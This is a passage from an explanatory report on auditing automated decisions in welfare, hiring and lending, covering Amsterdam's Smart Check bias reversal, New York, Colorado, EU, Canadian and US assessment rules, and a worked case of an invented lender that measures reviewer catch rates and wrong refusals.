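In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but each was hardly more likely to find something. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, but found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

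One bias showed up in the test before launch, but the other appeared only in the live pilot. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare its decisions with theirs. If the city had sent a random share of applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether they would have done better with the same applicants.

In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to stop. The council considered it disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amnesty International and some recipients think public bodies shouldn't use AI for such decisions at all. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers nine countries, calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination. The caseworkers' own bias weakens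 the case for returning to human selection, but the council's objection would apply even to a model that treated every group alike.

### What group figures can miss

**Missing data.** Amsterdam could test for bias by nationality because it had recorded its applicants' nationalities. An employer often doesn't know applicants' race or disabilities. It can ask them to volunteer the information and keep the answers away from recruiters, but people who fear discrimination may decline. Estimating race from names and postcodes doesn't rely on applicants' answers, but it puts some people in the wrong group. Privacy law can also stop outside auditors from seeing individual records. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports instead designed tests that the city ran itself, sharing only the totals. Lighthouse had to trust the city to some extent, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce all its earlier results.

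Some deployers haven't checked whether their systems affect groups unequally. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

**Small groups.** In the appeals example, Group B won 5 of its 10 appeals. Its true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the assessor can't conclude that the two groups' appeals are equally likely to succeed. Combining several months of results narrows this range. If a group is still too small for statistics, the assessor can read every file.

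Groups can also overlap in ways that hide a disparity. For example, an employer with equal numbers of applicants in four groups might interview 80% of local men, 76% of local women, 76% of migrant men and 56% of migrant women. Women's interview rate is 0.85 times men's, and migrants' rate is 0.85 times locals', so the employer passes both tests. But migrant women's rate is only 0.70 times local men's. This matters in practice, since Rotterdam's algorithm targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. However, checking every combination soon produces groups too small to compare reliably.

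Even a clear gap between groups doesn't show which individuals' cases the deployer should reopen. Barach proposes changing a candidate's protected traits, and any data that stand in for them, to those of the favoured group and scoring the candidate again. A person would then review any decision that changed. In a test on public data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that this method ranked highest found 55% of the people whom the protected traits had harmed. Selecting people for review by their group found 6%. But Barach used the same method to define who had been harmed, so the test doesn't show how many real victims of discrimination the method would find. The method would also miss the effect of any stand-in that nobody had listed.

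### Audits, monitoring and Colorado's repeal

Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias in the past year. The employer must publish a summary of selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations such as Hispanic women, and the ratio of each group's rate to the highest group's. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants may be able to use that ratio as evidence for a discrimination claim.

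Few employers seem to publish audits. A 2024 study by researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports found audits for only 18 of 391 employers. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

New York State's comptroller found in December 2025 that the city wasn't enforcing the law effectively. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain.

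The ICO expects UK employers that automate recruitment decisions to test them regularly and review them for bias every month, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). Frequent checks are more likely than an annual audit to catch a reversal like Smart Check's. A small employer may reject too few people in a month to learn much, so it should also keep a running total.

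Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 law imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the 2026 act that replaced it drops that duty and doesn't mention discrimination (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*).

Critics of the 2024 law argued that it was unworkable, would slow innovation and would burden small companies most. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case. President Trump's administration also argues that such laws push developers to make decisions on the basis of race and sex. This concern has some substance, since the city corrected Smart Check by weighting people's records differently according to their nationality. But a deployer that finds a gap can respond in other ways, such as removing an irrelevant question, gathering better data or no longer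 using the tool.

The main argument for a specific duty to check for unequal effects is that refused borrowers can't detect group patterns from their own letters. Suing under general discrimination law usually requires evidence that only the lender could have, and the lender may never have collected it if it had no duty to check.

The new right to human review could help many people, but it will do least for groups that seldom use it. If Group A asks for reviews four times as often as Group B, as in the appeals example, the remedy will widen the gap between them. A deployer could detect this by comparing who receives adverse decisions with who asks for a review, but Colorado's act doesn't require that comparison.

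## Carrying out an assessment, with a worked case

A deployer is unlikely to compare who gets refused with who asks for a review unless a law requires it or someone decides to carry out an assessment. Several existing instruments cover part of that work, but they differ in who must use them, which questions they contain, and what happens after someone completes the form.

### What existing instruments require

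The checklist on human oversight that the EDPS published in May 2026 is the closest in subject. The EDPS wrote it to help EU institutions find gaps in their own arrangements, and warns that it isn't a formal test of compliance. Under the checklist, operators who supervise a system should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks at the same time, and they should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Two people should independently check high-impact decisions, and the institution needs a set way to settle their disagreements. The institution should also reconsider its oversight after each system update, because staff may have trained on a version that behaved differently.

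Most of the items concern whether an arrangement exists rather than how well it works. For example, an institution that measures how often its staff detect errors can satisfy the relevant item even if they detect only one error in ten.

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* will make a *fundamental rights impact assessment* compulsory for some deployers. These are public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of listed high-risk system, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe:

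- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

This covers most of a human-agency assessment, but describing oversight doesn't show that it works. A lender could accurately describe a team that reviews thousands of applications without mentioning how many errors the team misses.

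The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final template and send the completed form to the authority that supervises AI products in their country. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lets them shorten the work by referring to the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for high-risk processing.

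Two provisions could weaken the duty. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment by the system's provider, who can't know how long a particular lender's staff spend on each file. Under the Omnibus, if a provider has sold a system before the high-risk rules start, further copies can come into use without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A lender that buys such a copy in 2028 could argue that it doesn't have to do an assessment.

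Canada's federal departments already have to complete a scored questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions, and sorts systems into four levels. It covers software that only assists a decision, so a department can't avoid it by labelling a system "decision support". The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the requirements for each level. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need review by at least two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

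The scoring has some odd effects. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, only 52 of them for the decision's impact. A system with all 52 and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". No real project would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows how little a severe impact counts on its own. Departments that don't know an answer must pick the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk lowers the total. And if a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, and so from Level III to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

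*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advisory note for EU-funded researchers, avoids this kind of total. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note's method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A grave risk to one right therefore stays visible, although two assessors may disagree about its level.

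In April 2025, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a similar duty in memo M-25-21. The memo covers *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and, where appropriate, offer human review and appeals. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The "principal basis" test is narrower than Colorado's and may leave out a score that is one factor among several.

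ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives any organisation guidance on carrying out and documenting an AI impact assessment. It is voluntary and has no pass mark.

| | EDPS checklist | AI Act, Article 27 | Canada's tool | Memo M-25-21 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Nobody; meant for EU institutions | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Federal departments | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
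| When | Any time | Before first use | At the start of design and again before launch | Before use | Throughout the system's life |
| Who checks the assessor | Nobody | An authority receives the form | Experts, from Level II | A reviewer in the agency who didn't develop the system | Up to the organisation |
| Publication | Not required | Not required by Article 27 | Results go online | Not required for the assessment itself | Up to the organisation |
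| What follows | Improvements, if the institution makes them | No set consequence | Duties that depend on the level | Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply | Up to the organisation |

Colorado no longer requires impact assessments, but Davis Polk notes that developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and give them instructions for monitoring and human review. A deployer that still wants to do an assessment can at least start from that information.

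### Timing, independence and repetition

An assessment before launch can't include appeal figures because nobody has appealed yet. Canada's second round also comes before launch, so it has the same gap. A deployer should therefore assess the design before buying or building the system, test reviewers with seeded cases in a pilot, and measure real decisions and appeals about six months after launch.

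After that, it should repeat the assessment on a schedule and whenever something important changes. Canadian departments must do a new assessment after a significant modification, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. But a manager who cuts review time from ten minutes to two, without changing the software, may weaken human control more than a new model would. New thresholds, new staff targets, a new group of applicants and a sudden rise in successful appeals are also good reasons to reassess. Article 27 covers many of these changes because it requires deployers to update any listed element that is out of date, but deployers have to notice the changes themselves.

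All five instruments rely heavily on the organisation assessing itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* quotes a recital under which EU deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups and independent experts, so they may leave them out. Canadian departments can choose a paid contractor as a peer reviewer. A deployer that can't afford an outside assessor should at least pick someone who doesn't report to the person running the system. It should also publish the results and its definition of an error, but keep the seeded cases secret so reviewers can't learn them.

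### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender receives 50,000 applications for personal loans in six months. Its software approves 30,000 and refuses 8,000 without human review. It sends the other 12,000 to reviewers with a recommendation. The reviewers have 400 hours in all, or two minutes per application.

| Route | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
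| Software refuses | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Software recommends approval, reviewer decides | 5,000 | 4,960 | 40 |
| Software recommends refusal, reviewer decides | 7,000 | 210 | 6,790 |
| Total | 50,000 | 35,170 | 14,830 |

No member of staff saw 54% of the refusals (8,000 of 14,830).

Before collecting more data, the assessor writes down that a refusal counts as wrong if the lender's own criteria, applied to the correct facts, required approval. Otherwise the people who run the system could explain away awkward cases afterwards. This definition doesn't cover whether the criteria are fair, so the assessor has to check that separately.

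The assessor then places 200 wrong refusals among the reviewers' cases, which adds about seven hours' work. At the end of the six months, the assessor draws 500 refusals at random from those that nobody appealed. Experienced loan officers from another department decide these cases again without seeing the score. They can telephone the applicant and have half an hour for each case, so the re-check takes 250 hours.

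| Measure | Result | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, recommended refusals | 210 of 7,000 (3%) | Full count |
| Override rate, recommended approvals | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) | Full count |
| Catch rate, seeded wrong refusals | 44 of 200 (22%) | 17% to 28% |
| Appeal rate | 890 of 14,830 (6%) | Full count |
| Overturn rate | 400 of 890 (45%) | Full count |
| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | 60 of 500 (12%) | 9% to 15% |

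Nobody appealed 13,940 of the refusals. If 12% of those were wrong, the lender wrongly refused about 1,670 people in addition to the 400 who won their appeals:

share of wrong refusals corrected on appeal = 400 ÷ (400 + 1,670) = 19%

Allowing for chance in the sample, there could be from 1,300 to 2,100 uncorrected errors, and appeals could have corrected between 16% and 24% of the total. Even 1,300 uncorrected errors and a 24% correction rate would be a poor result. With a sample of 50 and the same 12% error rate, the range would have been about 600 to 3,400 uncorrected errors, and the lender could have argued that the problem was small.

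These ranges allow only for chance. If the loan officers wrongly disagreed with 3% of the correct refusals, nearly 3 of the 12 percentage points would come from their own mistakes. A second officer should therefore decide some of the same files as a check. The calculation also assumes that all 490 unsuccessful appeals deserved to fail and that every successful one exposed an error.

The re-check also provides a rough test of the reviewers. About 14% of all refusals were wrong (2,070 of 14,830). If that rate also held for the 6,790 recommended refusals that reviewers confirmed, the reviewers let through about 950 errors. They changed another 210 recommended refusals, so they caught at most 18% of the errors, which is close to the seeded result. The assessor forgot to seed any correct refusals, so the lender can't tell how many of the 210 changes were mistakes. The next test should include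 some correct refusals.

### Who appealed

Native speakers of the language the lender writes in appealed 790 of their 9,830 refusals, or 8%. Other applicants appealed 100 of 5,000, or 2%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

If refusals were wrong equally often in both groups, and both groups won 45% of their appeals, appeals would have corrected about 25% of the wrong refusals among first-language speakers and 7% among everyone else. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because the software may make more mistakes about one group. A random sample of 500 unappealed refusals would include only about 176 from people with another first language. If 21 of those were wrong, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 8% to 18%. To compare the groups, the assessor should draw a separate sample from each.

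Reading the 60 wrong refusals showed that in 36 of them, the software had misread the income of someone who was paid weekly. Scaled up, that fault accounts for about 1,000 unappealed refusals, with a plausible range of 700 to 1,400.

The assessor could report all this to the board in a paragraph:

> We wrongly refused about 2,070 applicants in six months (plausible range 1,700 to 2,500) and have corrected 400 of those refusals. Our reviewers miss about four in five wrong refusals, so we should treat the refusals they confirm as automated. Applicants with another first language appeal a quarter as often as everyone else, and we don't know whether we also refuse them wrongly more often. A fault in how the software reads weekly pay caused 36 of the 60 errors we found. We have not measured wrong approvals.

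### Choosing what to do

A board that sees the results first may choose whichever rule lets it carry on, so it should agree in advance which findings would lead to which action. These rules are a reasonable start:

| Action | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Redesign the system | Many errors share a cause that the deployer can fix |
| Give reviewers more time | A trial shows that they catch clearly more errors with more time, without spoiling many correct decisions |
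| Automate fully, with safeguards | The law allows it, re-checks find few errors, and people in every group can and do use a quick appeal |
| Withdraw the system | Serious harm arrives before any correction can, the deployer has no lawful basis for using the system, or it can't bring errors below its limit |

Extending each review from two minutes to ten would bring the total for the 12,000 applications to 2,000 hours, five times as many as now, and the 8,000 automatic refusals still wouldn't get a review. The lender should test longer reviews on seeded cases, but only after it fixes the fault with weekly pay. Until then, the trial would partly measure how well reviewers spot an error that software could avoid.

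Full automation would free the reviewers' 400 hours, enough for 800 appeals at half an hour each. If 45% of those succeeded, as now, they would correct 360 refusals, compared with at most 210 that review corrects today. But 800 more people would have to appeal, and the lender would be relying on them to correct the errors of software that is wrong in a large share of its refusals.

Withdrawing the system would mean deciding all 50,000 applications by hand. At half an hour each, that would take 25,000 hours, and most applicants would wait much longer for an answer. A refused applicant can usually try another lender, so the harm is less urgent than an unpaid rent bill. The lender can instead stop using the software just for the people it is known to assess wrongly.

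The best choice is therefore to redesign, with safeguards in the meantime:

1. From today, staff calculate income by hand for every weekly-paid applicant whom the software would refuse.
2. The lender corrects the rule and uses its records to find refused applicants with weekly pay. It decides their applications again without waiting for them to appeal.
3. Every refusal letter explains that software made or shaped the decision, and tells people in several languages how to appeal.
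4. Reviewers stop checking recommended approvals. They spend 167 hours on these and change 40. The same hours would cover about 330 appeals, slightly more than the 300 extra that would arrive if everyone appealed as often as first-language speakers.
5. After three months, the loan officers re-check another 500 unappealed refusals.

The fourth step may lead the lender to make up to 40 more bad loans. The lender should also check a sample of approvals, because lending to someone who can't repay harms the borrower too.

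The board also has to set a pass mark for the second re-check. Suppose it requires the whole plausible range for the error rate to fall below 5%. The lender would then pass only if the officers found no more than 15 errors in 500. Correcting the weekly-pay rule won't be enough, because the first re-check found 24 errors with other causes. If the lender still fails, it should stop issuing automatic refusals. The 5% limit is a judgement about how many wrong refusals are tolerable, which can't be determined by a statistical test, and the board should explain it publicly.

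If a vendor supplied the software, the lender may not be able to do the second step alone. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises buyers to ask about this before signing, including whether they will be able to reconstruct a decision and who can pause the system. An EU lender will probably need much of the same material for Article 27.

### Paperwork and targets

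Critics have long argued that assessments of this kind turn into paperwork. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) summarises two of their objections to ethics checklists. The first is that a fixed set of questions can't replace judgement, because what matters depends on the context. The second is that people may believe they have met the requirement just because they have answered every question.

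Prégent and Grinbaum still use a checklist in their training for engineers and ethics reviewers, but only to help people get started. Small groups then argue about which problems are most serious, choose measures and justify the trade-offs. This answers the first objection well but the second less well, because a company's staff can have an excellent discussion and leave the system as it was.

Better guidance has a similar limit, because a deployer that wants a merely formal exercise can still produce one. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes deployers through an Article 27 assessment in five phases, and CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* presents it as a way to avoid such an exercise. Longer forms don't prevent one either. An earlier version of Canada's tool had 51 risk questions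 and 34 on precautions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and the present one has 21 more in total.

AI has made the paperwork easier to produce. In *No Walkovers*, a BIICL article on human rights impact assessments, Rowena Rodrigues expects AI-assisted assessments to become standard. She warns that assessors may accept a plausible draft without checking it. For example, an assessor examining a lender's reviewers may sign a generated report with as little thought as the reviewers gave the loans. Rodrigues wants assessors to record which tools they used, what the tools found and where a person disagreed.

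The best reply to the paperwork criticism is to require evidence that someone had to go and find. Nobody can complete the invented lender's assessment from its policies, because the seeded cases and the re-check produce results that its managers don't know in advance. Agreeing on the consequences beforehand also makes it harder to file the report and do nothing. The objection about cost remains, because a small lender may not have 250 hours for a re-check. Re-checking 100 files would take 50 hours, though, and would probably still have exposed the fault with weekly pay.

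Setting a target can distort other measures as easily as it distorts override rates, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate can plant obvious errors, and a manager who has to reduce successful appeals can make the appeal form harder to find.

The lender can make this harder by using several measures, so that manipulating one shows up in another. Seeded correct refusals will expose reviewers who object to everything, and the re-check will keep finding errors even if managers discourage appeals. The re-check is the hardest of these to manipulate, because its results improve when the lender wrongly refuses fewer people, and faking an improvement would require influencing the loan officers or the sample. If the lender can afford only one outsider, that person should therefore choose the files and oversee the re-check.
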